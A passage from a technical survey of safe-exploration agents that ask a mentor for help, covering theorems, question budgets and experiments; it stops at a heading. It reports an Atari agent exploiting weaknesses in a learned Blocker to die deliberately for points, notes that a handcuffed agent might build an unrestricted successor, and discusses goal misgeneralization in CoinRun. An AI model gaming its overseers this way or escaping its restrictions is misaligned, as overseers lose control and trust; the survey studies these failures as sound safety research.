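This calculation, however, belongs to an imaginary environment in which the agent gets a warning whenever it is about to discard the true hypothesis. In the real one, it discards the truth with probability at most ηM. The theorem therefore bounds the chance of asking more than K questions. Keeping only the dependence on T, this chance is of order

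T^(−1/4) + T^(1/4)/K.

With the constants set to 1, it is about 6 percent for T = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000. The first term remains no matter how large K is, so the theorem doesn't bound the expected number of questions. The theorem also leaves a small chance that an agent that has discarded the truth will drive into a trap.

The regret compared with the optimal policy is of order T^(3/4). Plaut and colleagues describe this bound, too, as linear in the number of states, but Kosoy states it in terms of the number of hypotheses, M, with a factor of M^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, this factor alone makes the bound larger than the greatest possible regret unless T exceeds a trillion.

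### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of MDPs. Other Bayesian agents allow environments that depend on the whole history, so the same position may be safe in summer and deadly in winter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in 2021 that an agent learning without help must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it, if it is certain to become optimal in every such environment. They proposed an agent whose performance approaches a mentor's. It explores only by letting the mentor act, with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain.

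Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already combined a mentor with worst-case planning. Their agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models and another over a countable set of mentor policies. In each round it collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, say 95 percent. It then looks for the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. A policy's value in a model is its expected discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

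To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor policy from its current beliefs and computes the value that policy would achieve in that world-model. It asks when this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or when the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the rover considers two models, with probabilities of 60 and 36 percent. The familiar route has a value of 0.6 in both. A shortcut has a value of 0.9 in the more probable model and 0 in the other, where it ends in a crater. On its own, the rover would take the familiar route, because the shortcut's worst case is 0. If it draws the more probable model and a mentor who takes the shortcut, the mentor's route has a value 0.3 higher than the rover's. The rover asks if this difference exceeds a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 2, which happens with probability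 15 percent.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. The number of questions is therefore sublinear, but the result doesn't give its growth rate. For example, a probability of 1/ln t in round t goes to zero but leads to about 79,000 questions in a million rounds. The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's own history, so an agent already in Hell could satisfy it.

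A separate theorem addresses this gap. Take any event E that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. With high probability, the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time. Either the mentor does so, or it never happens. The designers don't have to specify E. The probability that this fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c depends on E.

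The proof considers a world-model that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two models fit the observations equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always keeps the zero-reward model in its set. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, and the agent either prefers some other action or asks the mentor.

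The required pessimism can be extreme. For w = 0.001, c = 0.01 and a failure probability of 1 percent, β has to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while at the beginning. The agent's beliefs at the end of that period would become its new prior, which would probably give the true environment much more weight.

### Imitating a mentor who acts at random

An agent that only imitates doesn't need a model of the environment. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent sees no rewards and has a prior over a countable set of mentor policies, which may be random and may depend on the whole history. This covers cases that the distance-based agent of Plaut and colleagues can't handle, such as two doctors with different standards who take turns as the mentor.

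The agent keeps every policy whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all more probable ones. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest that any of the kept policies assigns to that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

Suppose the operator turns left with probability 70 percent under one of the two remaining policies and 50 percent under the other. The rover then turns left with probability 50 percent, right with probability 30 percent, and asks with probability 20 percent. It asks less often as the remaining policies' probabilities get closer.

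The agent never takes an action with a higher probability than the policies it keeps assign to it. As long as the mentor's true policy is among them, an event that is unlikely under the mentor can't become much more likely under the agent. Cohen and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on the probability of any such event. They compare complete histories, so the bound accounts for the effect of earlier mistakes on later situations.

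They also prove that the probability of asking converges to zero in mean cube, meaning that the expected value of its cube goes to zero. This limit alone doesn't determine how many questions the agent has asked by a given round. If the expected cubes also have a finite sum S, then by Hölder's inequality the expected number of questions in T rounds is at most S^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

In a toy example, the mentor chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives about half a million possible policies. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the agent asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client left. Only three rounds in eight call for a recommendation,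 so the agent asked the mentor in roughly 4 percent of those rounds. The simulated mentor's policy was on the agent's list, as the theory requires.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) changes the scale of rewards instead of using the 2020 agent's worst-case planning. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −B, where B is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new.

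Let B = 999, and suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.9. A new scheme would raise this to 1 but might lead to a reward of −999 forever. The scheme is worth trying only if the probability of that outcome is below 1 in 10,000.

Most of the time the agent simply maximizes its expected discounted reward. It hands control to a mentor in two situations:

- If the highest expected value it can find is −1 or less, a mentor acts for one round.
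- Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) rounds, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

Ebtekar and Cohen bound both kinds of help. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the expected number of handovers for safety is at most

(B / (1 − γ)) · ln(1/w),

where w is again the prior weight of the true environment. The expected number of rounds that mentors spend on exploration is at most

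T^(2/3) · ln T / (4(1 − γ)).

The bound on safety handovers is constant but can be large. If B = 999, γ = 0.9 and w = 2^(−100), it is about 692,000. In a million rounds, exploration adds at most 15,000 handovers, each lasting about 23 rounds near the end. Mentors spend at most about 345,000 rounds exploring in total. A platform with a budget of 10,000 could not rely on these bounds to stay within it, even though the share of rounds with a mentor goes to zero.

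With this help, the agent does nearly as well as the best of its mentors in all but about T^(2/3) of the first T rounds, though the actual exponent is slightly larger than 2/3. This comparison excludes mentors that the agent hardly ever chooses. Like Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen compare the policies from the agent's current history onwards, so they also need a separate safety theorem.

That theorem uses a prior over all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The prior includes environments in which the reward drops to −B forever once some event E happens. If a program of K bits can recognize E, these environments have a combined weight of at least about 2^(−K). If B is at least 2^(K+c), for a constant c that the theorem doesn't specify, the possible loss is large enough that the agent never causes E before a mentor does.

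Covering events that take one more bit to describe therefore doubles B, which doubles the bound on safety handovers. The protection also ends after E has occurred enough times. If B is 1,000 times the minimum, the theorem guarantees that only mentors cause the first 36 occurrences of E, but it doesn't rule out the agent causing the 37th.

Compared with the 2020 agent, the new one has a simpler rule for asking and explicit rates, and its safety condition doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. Ebtekar and Cohen list several weaknesses. The mentors must remain safe even when they take over in a situation the agent created. The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor could be unable to stop it. The agent also avoids harmless new outcomes because it can't tell good novelty from bad.

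### Does the prior have to contain the truth?

All the Bayesian guarantees assume that the prior gives the truth positive probability, but they differ in what the truth includes. Kosoy's list of hypotheses must contain the true combination of environment and mentor. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee requires the true environment to be in one class and the mentor's policy in another. The guarantee for the Golden Handcuffs agent requires positive prior probability only for the true environment, because the agent runs its mentors without predicting them. The guarantee for the imitator of Cohen and colleagues requires it only for the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues use no prior, but they also assume a class that contains the mentor's policy, along with local generalization.

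An agent can be confident and wrong if the true hypothesis is not on its list. Suppose that under every hypothesis on Kosoy's list, the left branch is safe and the operator sometimes takes it, but a storm has turned that branch into a trap. Because the hypotheses all agree, the rover will turn left without asking.

A larger class reduces this danger. Cohen and Hutter consider the class of all computable random environments large enough to make the assumption harmless. But each environment in such a large class has a very small weight. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^(−30). For a failure probability of 1 percent, 1 − β in the 2020 agent would have to be below 10^(−32). In the Golden Handcuffs bounds, this weight enters only through its logarithm, which contributes a factor of 69.

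The largest classes also make the agent impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues get a computable imitator by limiting the mentor policies to programs that run in linear time. Cohen and Hutter similarly restrict the complexity of their environments, but their agent is still practical only for very simple classes.

### Can the agent surpass its mentor?

An agent that never sees rewards can't tell when its mentor is doing badly. The agents in Plaut et al. and Cohen et al. therefore aim only to match the mentor. In a game where heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, a mentor who flips a fair coin earns 750,000 on average over a million rounds, and so does a perfect imitator.

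Cohen and Hutter use this game to show that their pessimistic agent can do better. Its long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1, whatever the value of β. Kosoy's guarantee is stronger, because it compares the agent with the optimal policy. The coin-flipping mentor meets both of Kosoy's conditions, since neither action is a trap and the mentor often chooses heads. An agent that always asked would lose 250,000 compared with the best policy, while the regret of Kosoy's agent grows only like T^(3/4).

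The Golden Handcuffs agent can also exceed its mentors by choosing better among familiar actions. The safety theorem rules out improvements that require a simple event no mentor has ever caused, because it applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors as a partial remedy, if formal verification can establish their safety.

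The table compares the five agents with detailed guarantees. The benchmark column also shows whether the comparison starts from the first round or from the history the agent has already produced.

| Agent | Main assumptions | Benchmark | Proved about questions | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Known class contains the mentor's fixed policy; local generalization | Mentor, from the first round | Expected number of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Yes, but often slow |
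| Kosoy | Finite list contains the environment and mentor; mentor avoids traps | Optimal policy, from the first round | Order T^(1/4) with high probability; no bound on the expected number | Yes |
| Cohen and Hutter | Countable classes contain the environment and the mentor's policy | Mentor, from the agent's history | Probability of asking goes to zero; no rate | Approximately, for restricted classes |
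| Cohen and colleagues | Countable class contains the mentor's policy | Mentor's probability of any event, from the first round | Probability of asking goes to zero in mean cube | Yes, for linear-time policies |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Environment is computable; mentors are safe | Best mentor, from the agent's history | Order T^(2/3) log T rounds of exploration, plus a constant for safety | No |

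## How safety weakens as the budget shrinks

In Plaut and colleagues' published settings, the horizon T and the input dimension n determine how many questions the distance-based agent asks. A hospital is more likely to start with a budget, say 10,000 questions, and want to know how safe the agent can be within it. Plaut and colleagues don't give a formula for this, but two of their results imply one.

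### From the theorems to a curve

Corollary 4 of the 2026 version bounds the number of wrong proposals by the default learner, and Theorem 5 turns this number into bounds on regret and questions. If we leave out logarithms and all constants, including d, L, 1/σ and the number of actions, an agent with k random questions and distance ε has

wrong proposals ≈ T/k,

regret ≈ ε · T/k,

questions ≈ k + T/k + 1/ε^n.

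Now let B be the total budget.

1. Random questions can't use more than the whole budget, so k is at most B.
2. The same is true of questions about unfamiliar inputs, so 1/ε^n is at most B, and ε can't be smaller than B^(−1/n).
3. If each kind of question gets a fixed share of the budget, the agent reaches both limits up to a constant. Its regret is then about B^(−1/n) · T/B, or

   regret ≈ T / B^(1+1/n).

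4. Wrong proposals lead to about T/B further questions, which fit into the budget if B is at least √T.
5. The regret bound falls below 1 when B exceeds T^(n/(n+1)). This threshold is never less than √T, so step 4 adds no further condition.

If the mentor is perfectly safe, the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe is at most its additive regret, so a regret bound of 1 or more gives no safety guarantee. The table shows the result for a million rounds.

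| Input dimension n | Regret, B = 1,000 | Regret, B = 10,000 | Regret, B = 100,000 | Budget at which the bound is 1 | Questions in the published settings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 40 | 3.2 | 285,000 | 534,000 |

With ten input dimensions, the agent has to ask in more than a quarter of all rounds before the bound is informative. A budget of a million questions lowers the bound only to 0.25, although an agent that asks in every round has no regret.

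The published settings don't lie on this curve. Their distance, T^(−1/(n+1)), requires only about T^(n/(n+1)) questions about unfamiliar inputs, fewer than the number of random questions. A smaller distance would lower the regret from T^(−1/(2n+2)) to T^(−1/(2n)) while keeping the total number of questions at the same order. Over a million rounds, the regret would fall from 0.03 to 0.001 in one dimension, but only from 0.53 to 0.50 in ten.

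The formula also shows how long a given budget lasts. The bound reaches 1 at T = B^(1+1/n), so 10,000 questions cover about 100 million rounds in one dimension, a million in two and 25,000 in ten. If the hospital wants a bound of 0.01, these horizons shrink by a factor of 100, to a million rounds in one dimension, 10,000 in two and 250 in ten. In the last two cases, the doctors could answer every question.

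### Restoring the logarithm

The calculation so far is optimistic because it omits the factor d log k + 1/σ, which appears in the bound on wrong proposals for smooth adversaries. Even with d = 1 and without the 1/σ, the logarithm raises the budget at which the bound is 1 from 10,000 to about 49,000 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, the budget rises to about 3.3 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

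A longer horizon helps slowly. The next table gives the published regret bound, T^(−1/(2n+2)) · ln T, with every other constant set to 1.

| Input dimension n | A million rounds | A billion rounds | A trillion rounds | Horizon beyond which the bound stays below 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 24 million |
| 10 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 | about 10^44 |

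In ten dimensions, the bound rises until about 3.6 billion rounds, because the logarithm at first grows faster than the power of T shrinks. Restoring 1/σ, with σ = 0.01, raises the entry for one dimension and a million rounds from 0.44 to 3.6.

The logarithm isn't necessary if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, but then d can be the problem. In the earlier threshold example, d is about 20. An agent with L = 1 and a million rounds makes at most 20T/k wrong proposals, and asks at most 2/ε questions about unfamiliar inputs when its proposal is right. The best choice is to use half the budget for random questions, which gives

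regret ≤ 40T / (B²/4 − 20T).

The bound is 0.11 for a budget of 40,000 questions, 0.5 for 20,000 and 8 for 10,000. Below about 8,900 questions there is no bound, because the random questions and the corrections of wrong proposals would exceed the budget on their own. The simplified curve gave 0.01 for 10,000 questions. For this particular mentor, the hospital would do better with the bucket algorithm, whose regret is at most 0.5 for the same budget.

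The bound for smooth adversaries has another weakness: the learner uses the baseline distribution β to build its list of policies, so it has to know β. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) proves that for some classes of VC dimension d, an adversary can otherwise force at least

(1/12) · √(dT(1 − σ)/σ)

mistakes, or T/24 if that is smaller. This holds even if the learner sees every answer and one rule in its class is perfect. For thresholds with σ = 0.01, the minimum is about 830 mistakes in a million rounds.

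If mistakes under full feedback grow like √T, asking at random leaves about T/√k wrong proposals, and the regret curve becomes T/B^(1/2+1/n). In one dimension, the budget at which the bound equals 1 rises from T^(1/2) to T^(2/3), which is from 1,000 to 10,000 questions when T is one million. In two dimensions, the bound is T/B, which exceeds 1 for every budget smaller than the horizon.

### Halving the budget

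Other guarantees also weaken when the budget shrinks, but at different rates. The table below shows the effect of halving the budget from 10,000 to 5,000 over a million rounds, with 100 experts where applicable. The fourth row uses a change from 100,000 to 50,000 instead, because its rate holds only for larger budgets.

| Guarantee | Regret bound | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Random asking, no perfect expert | T√(ln N / (2k)) | 1.4 | 15,170 to 21,460 mistakes |
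| Random asking, one perfect expert | 6T/k | 2 | 600 to 1,200 mistakes |
| Best-action queries, full feedback afterwards | T ln N / k | 2 | 461 to 921 mistakes |
| Best-action queries, no other feedback | T² ln N / k² | 4 | 461 to 1,842 mistakes |
| Distance-based agent, n = 1 | T/B² | 4 | total risk 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Distance-based agent, n = 2 | T/B^1.5 | 2.8 | 1 to 2.8 |
| Distance-based agent, n = 10 | T/B^1.1 | 2.1 | 40 to 85 |

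Asking fewer questions weakens the distance-based agent's safety in two ways. Halving the number of random questions allows twice as many wrong proposals. Halving the number of questions about unfamiliar inputs forces the agent to accept records that are further away, so each wrong proposal can do 2^(1/n) times as much harm. In ten dimensions (n = 10) this factor is only 1.07, but the bound was already too weak to be useful.

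The factors alone don't show how serious the change is. When no filter is perfect, the moderation platform's average regret rises from 1.5 to 2.1 percent of decisions, which it may be able to tolerate. A hospital whose bound on the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.25 to 1 no longer has a guarantee. In a multichain MDP, the regret bound is about T times the bound in the survival model, so the same change means the agent could lose all the reward instead of a quarter of it.

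Selective sampling doesn't fit in the table because its bounds don't take the budget as an input. Castro and colleagues note that the number of questions also varies much more than the regret does, so even a good estimate of the average is a poor basis for a cap on questions.

### When a hard cap runs out

Theorem 5 limits only the expected number of questions. Plaut and colleagues' safety proof requires the agent to ask whenever its closest matching record is more than ε away, however many questions it has already asked. An agent that has reached a cap on questions can't do this. Each wrong proposal it then follows can add up to LΔ to the regret, where Δ is the distance to its closest matching record, or up to 1 if it has no matching record. The default learner also stops improving, so the bound on wrong proposals no longer applies, and an adversary could make the learner wrong in every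 remaining round.

If the parameters suit the budget, a moderate reserve may prevent this. The number of random questions is rarely far from k. If all inputs lie in a bounded region, there is a fixed limit on how many questions the agent asks about unfamiliar inputs for which its proposal is correct. Only the number of wrong proposals can be much larger than expected. Markov's inequality guarantees just that this number has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 100 times its expected value.

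In the threshold example, however, the default learner can see at most 20 of its mistakes. With about 31,600 random questions, the expected number of wrong proposals is at most 632, and the probability that the actual number exceeds 1,000 is about 1 percent. A reserve of about 400 questions is enough to cover these wrong proposals, and about 400 more cover the randomness of the coin.

No reserve helps if the parameters require far more questions than the cap allows. Suppose the hospital uses the published distance in ten dimensions, 0.285, with inputs spread evenly over a unit cube. A ball with this radius contains at most 0.0009 percent of the cube's volume, so even 10,000 records cover at most 9 percent of it. The agent asks in almost every round until it uses up its 10,000 questions, within about 10,500 rounds. In the remaining 99 percent of the horizon, at least nine out of ten inputs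 are unfamiliar.

The hospital can avoid this by choosing a larger ε from the start and reserving part of the budget for random questions. The agent then asks less often but accepts more distant records, and its guarantee is still no better than the curve allows.

### A vanishing rate of questions on an endless task

Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as becoming self-sufficient because its rate of questions goes to zero. In the 2025 version, this means that some function g(T), the same for all environments, bounds the expected number of questions and satisfies g(T)/T → 0. The total number of questions may still grow without limit.

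In one dimension, a budget of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions falls to 1 percent of the rounds when the horizon is 100 million rounds, which allows the agent a million questions. In two dimensions, the budget falls to 1 percent at a trillion rounds, which allows 10 billion questions. In ten dimensions, reaching 1 percent takes 10^44 rounds.

The limit also compares different agents, because the designer chooses a new k and ε for each horizon. An agent with a longer horizon asks random questions at a lower rate, but that rate stays constant within a run.

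An endless task has no horizon to choose, and restarting with longer and longer horizons makes the total number of questions grow forever, so any fixed budget eventually runs out. If B stays fixed while T grows, the bound T/B^(1+1/n) grows in proportion to T. For example, a hospital that examines a million X-rays a year, describes each with two numbers and has a budget of 10,000 questions would reach a bound of 1 after the first year. To keep the bound constant, it would have to multiply its total budget by about 1.6 each time the total number of X-rays doubles. The earlier impossibility result confirms that a fixed budget is not enough for mentors with arbitrarily complicated policies, because any agent's worst-case regret then grows at least like √T.

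### Could fewer questions be enough?

These calculations for the distance-based agent all use upper bounds. A better proof might show that the agent needs far fewer questions, and a better agent might also need far fewer. The two impossibility results of Plaut and colleagues don't rule this out, because neither covers a learnable class of mentors together with local generalization.

The curve is far from the best possible in at least one simple case, where the mentor uses a threshold and the inputs are independent and uniform. The earlier threshold learner abstained only when a score fell between the known harmless and known harmful scores. If it asks the mentor in those cases instead, it makes no mistakes and needs an average of at most about 2 ln T questions over T rounds. By this formula, 10,000 questions would last for about e^5000 rounds, compared with 100 million on the curve. Each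 answer settles the right action for a range of scores, so the agent doesn't need a record near every input.

*Disagreement-Based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2022) extends this approach to classes of finite VC dimension and noisy answers, again with independent inputs from a fixed distribution. The learner keeps a set of rules that could still be the best and asks whenever they disagree about an input. After every M answers, it discards rules with too many errors on the disputed inputs. Its expected number of errors over the whole horizon exceeds the best rule's by less than 1/2.

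The number of questions depends on how many inputs are borderline. Under the earlier Tsybakov noise condition, where a larger α means fewer borderline inputs, the learner needs on the order of

d · T^(2/(α+2)) · log² T

questions. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. Without noise, the power of T disappears and d log² T remains, which is about 190 for d = 1 and a million rounds, times an unspecified constant.

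That constant can't be the same for every problem. In Plaut and colleagues' interval example, the VC dimension is only 2, the answers have no noise and the inputs are independent, yet an agent with few questions usually misses the mentor's interval. The number of questions must therefore depend on more than d and the noise.

Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound that captures part of this dependence. It uses the star number s of a class of rules, which is roughly the largest number of inputs such that, for each one, some rule clearly disagrees with the truth on that input but nearly agrees with it on all the others. For thresholds, s is at most 2, because only the labels of the two inputs next to the true threshold, one on each side, can change without affecting the rest. In the search for one harmful post among 1,000, s is about 1,000. If every true margin is at least ζ, a learner that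 guarantees regret below about ζT/s needs on the order of s/ζ² questions in the worst case.

Their upper bound contains the eluder dimension instead of the star number s. The eluder dimension is never smaller than the star number and is of the same order for many common classes, but the gap can be larger in general. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a variant of their algorithm replaces the eluder dimension with the disagreement coefficient, which is never larger than the eluder dimension. This coefficient measures how much of the input space the surviving rules still disagree on as they get closer to the truth.

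*Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (2021) studies the best possible trade-off between mistakes and questions for general VC classes, also with independent inputs. But all this work counts every mistake the same, whereas local generalization makes some mistakes nearly harmless. So it is still unknown whether the exponent 1 + 1/n on the budget is the best possible for the distance-based agent's problem.

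### Learning without a mentor

With a budget of zero, an agent can learn only from the consequences of its own actions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies when it can do this without irreparable harm. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round, it sees an input x and either commits to this policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while the reward for committing is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. A hospital could use such a system if abstaining meant following a standard protocol that was safe for every patient.

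The origin of the input space represents a completely familiar situation, where committing has a positive reward. The distance of an input x from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the input is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the agent observes this reward, with noise, only when it commits. Inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution. Regret compares the agent with the better of the two actions in each round.

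Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results. In the first, the inputs have an infinite average distance from the origin, and committing earns 1 − L‖x‖. An agent then has infinite expected regret if it commits in the first round with any fixed positive probability, or if it abstains for a fixed number of rounds before committing. Standard bandit algorithms behave this way because they learn by trying every action.

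In the second result, every input is at distance T. Committing earns 1 everywhere in one possible world and 1 − L‖x‖ in the other. An agent that never commits loses T in the first world, and one that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the second. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before it commits, so with L = 1 and a million rounds, its average regret over the two worlds is at least about 500,000. One question to a mentor who knew the better action would reduce this regret to zero.

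The algorithm avoids both kinds of failure where it can by exploring only near the origin.

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input lies in none of these cubes, the agent abstains.
3. Inside a cube, it commits unless the rewards it has seen there show that committing is harmful throughout. The test adds allowances for noise and for variation within the cube to the average observed reward, and the agent abstains if the sum is below zero.

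For a million rounds, the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a single commitment can lose at most about 14. Such losses are large, but the agent can make up for them over the remaining rounds.

The side length w balances two kinds of regret. In a cube where the average reward is −m, the agent needs about 1/m² commitments to detect the harm, each losing about m. This adds about 1/m to the regret, or at most about 1/w if m is at least of order w. There are about w^(−n) such cubes, so together they add at most about w^(−(n+1)). In cubes where the average reward is closer to zero, the agent may never learn that it should abstain, but it loses only about w per round, or wT in total. The two totals are equal at w = T^(−1/(n+2)).

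Leaving out factors that depend on L and the noise, the expected regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The second term is the number of rounds in which the agent abstains because the input is too unfamiliar. For any fixed distribution, the probability of abstaining goes to zero as T grows, so the regret is sublinear. But if the probability of a distance above r falls like 1/r, abstaining may still add about 72,000 to the regret over a million rounds.

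The first term is also large at realistic horizons. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T. With constants set to 1, the bound for the cautious algorithm falls below T only after about 24 million rounds in one dimension and about 10^20 in two. The algorithm must also be given L and the noise level in advance. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing information between neighbouring cubes and expanding the trusted region around cubes where committing has proved beneficial.

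Liaw and Plaut's guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor, since total regret grows with the horizon instead of going to zero. The agent learns that a region is dangerous only by incurring losses there. As they acknowledge, any single loss in their model becomes tolerable if the horizon is long enough. This isn't true of a patient's death or a state the agent can never leave.

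## Experiments with agents that ask for help

The guarantees for the distance-based agent assume an exact measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Trained neural networks don't provide one, so experimenters have tried substitutes, such as the agent's own confidence or a separate detector of unusual inputs. A basic test of any such rule is whether it does better than asking for help the same number of times at random.

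### Human blocking in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every step of an agent learning to play an Atari video game. For about four and a half hours, the person replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over all the checking, so the agent never chose when to get help.

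Saunders and colleagues picked one outcome in each of three Atari games to treat as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

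An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had seemed reliable for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, so that it could repeat the first level and collect more points. The Blocker had learned from 20,000 labelled frames, about 0.1 percent of what the agent had played by then. The agent had become an adversary because it earned points by finding situations that the Blocker misjudged. Some of the human labels were also wrong. After 20 minutes of corrections, a retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

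The cost of labelling depends on how rare the dangerous steps are:

human time = time per label × steps per dangerous step × dangerous examples needed.

In Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted the forbidden move only about once in 100,000 steps. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of uninterrupted labelling. Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to explore many rooms to find all the ledges it could fall from.

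Saunders and colleagues didn't compare their method with random questions, but random questions would teach an agent little about rare dangers. If one step in 100,000 is dangerous, 10,000 random questions include 0.1 dangerous steps on average. They suggest that the person could take a break while the agent is far from danger, but add that the rule for calling the person back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

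### Asking for a reset

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let the agent decide when to call for help. Their simulated robots could get into states they couldn't leave, for example by pushing a peg off a table. A classifier estimated the probability that the robot could still recover, and the agent asked for help when this fell below 50 percent. The helper then reset the environment and labelled some of the states since the last reset as recoverable or not.

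The helper needs few labels because, between two resets, all the recoverable states come before all the unrecoverable ones, so a binary search can find the boundary. If the middle state is recoverable, the boundary comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. This takes about 15 labels for 25,000 steps. In total, the agent needed about 1,000 labels to learn to put a mug in the right place and 2,100 to learn to insert a peg.

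Xie and colleagues' agent asked for 80 resets in the first task and 124 in the second, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. It asked less often as training went on. Two earlier methods with their own rules for requesting resets needed many more. Xie and colleagues didn't test random requests, so the nearest comparison is with resets at fixed intervals. On a simulated running robot, an agent that got a reset every 2,000 steps learned much more slowly per reset than one that asked.

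The agent asks for help only when it judges that it is already stuck, which is too late to prevent a failure. This is acceptable because the helper can put the peg back on the table. In a maze task, the agent moved around at random after it judged itself stuck, which gave the classifier more examples of unrecoverable states and improved learning. An agent in Plaut and colleagues' Hell could also move around at random, but it would never be reset.

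### A coin in an unfamiliar place

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024), which Plaut co-wrote, tests whether an agent asks for help before it makes a mistake. The task was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

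The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, which chose the action in each step where the first agent asked. Trinh and colleagues tried two kinds of rules for asking:

- Five rules used the agent's confidence. One, for example, asked if the most likely action had a probability below a threshold.
- Two rules used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and measures how far away a new input lands. One looked at the screen and the other at the agent's internal representation of it.

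By varying the thresholds, they could compare the rules at the same share of steps with help, over 1,000 levels.

Even a little help raised the average reward. But with help on the same share of steps, asking at random did significantly better than all five confidence rules and about as well as the anomaly detector. The confidence rules mostly made the agent ask at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

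Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds so that the agent would have asked for help in a given share of steps on the training levels. On the test levels, it asked in almost exactly the same share of steps, so moving the coin had barely changed how often its confidence was low.

Random asking probably did well because it brought in the mentor before the agent had passed the coin. If the agent takes 20 steps to approach and pass the coin, and asks in a random 10 percent of steps, the mentor has an 88 percent chance of acting at least once in those 20 steps. That chance would fall to 10 percent if a single step decided the outcome. So a good result for random asking in CoinRun does not justify relying on it where one wrong action is fatal.

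Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules directly on the test levels to see how much better such a rule could be. Both did far better than random asking, and also better than the mentor playing alone. With the rule that took the screen as input, the agent asked in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other rule took only the agent's internal representation as input. With it, the agent asked in 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

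The agent's representation apparently didn't contain the coin, since running to the right had always been enough. Local generalization can't hold in such a representation, because two screens that differ only in the coin's position look the same to the agent but may require different actions.

### Nineteen environments

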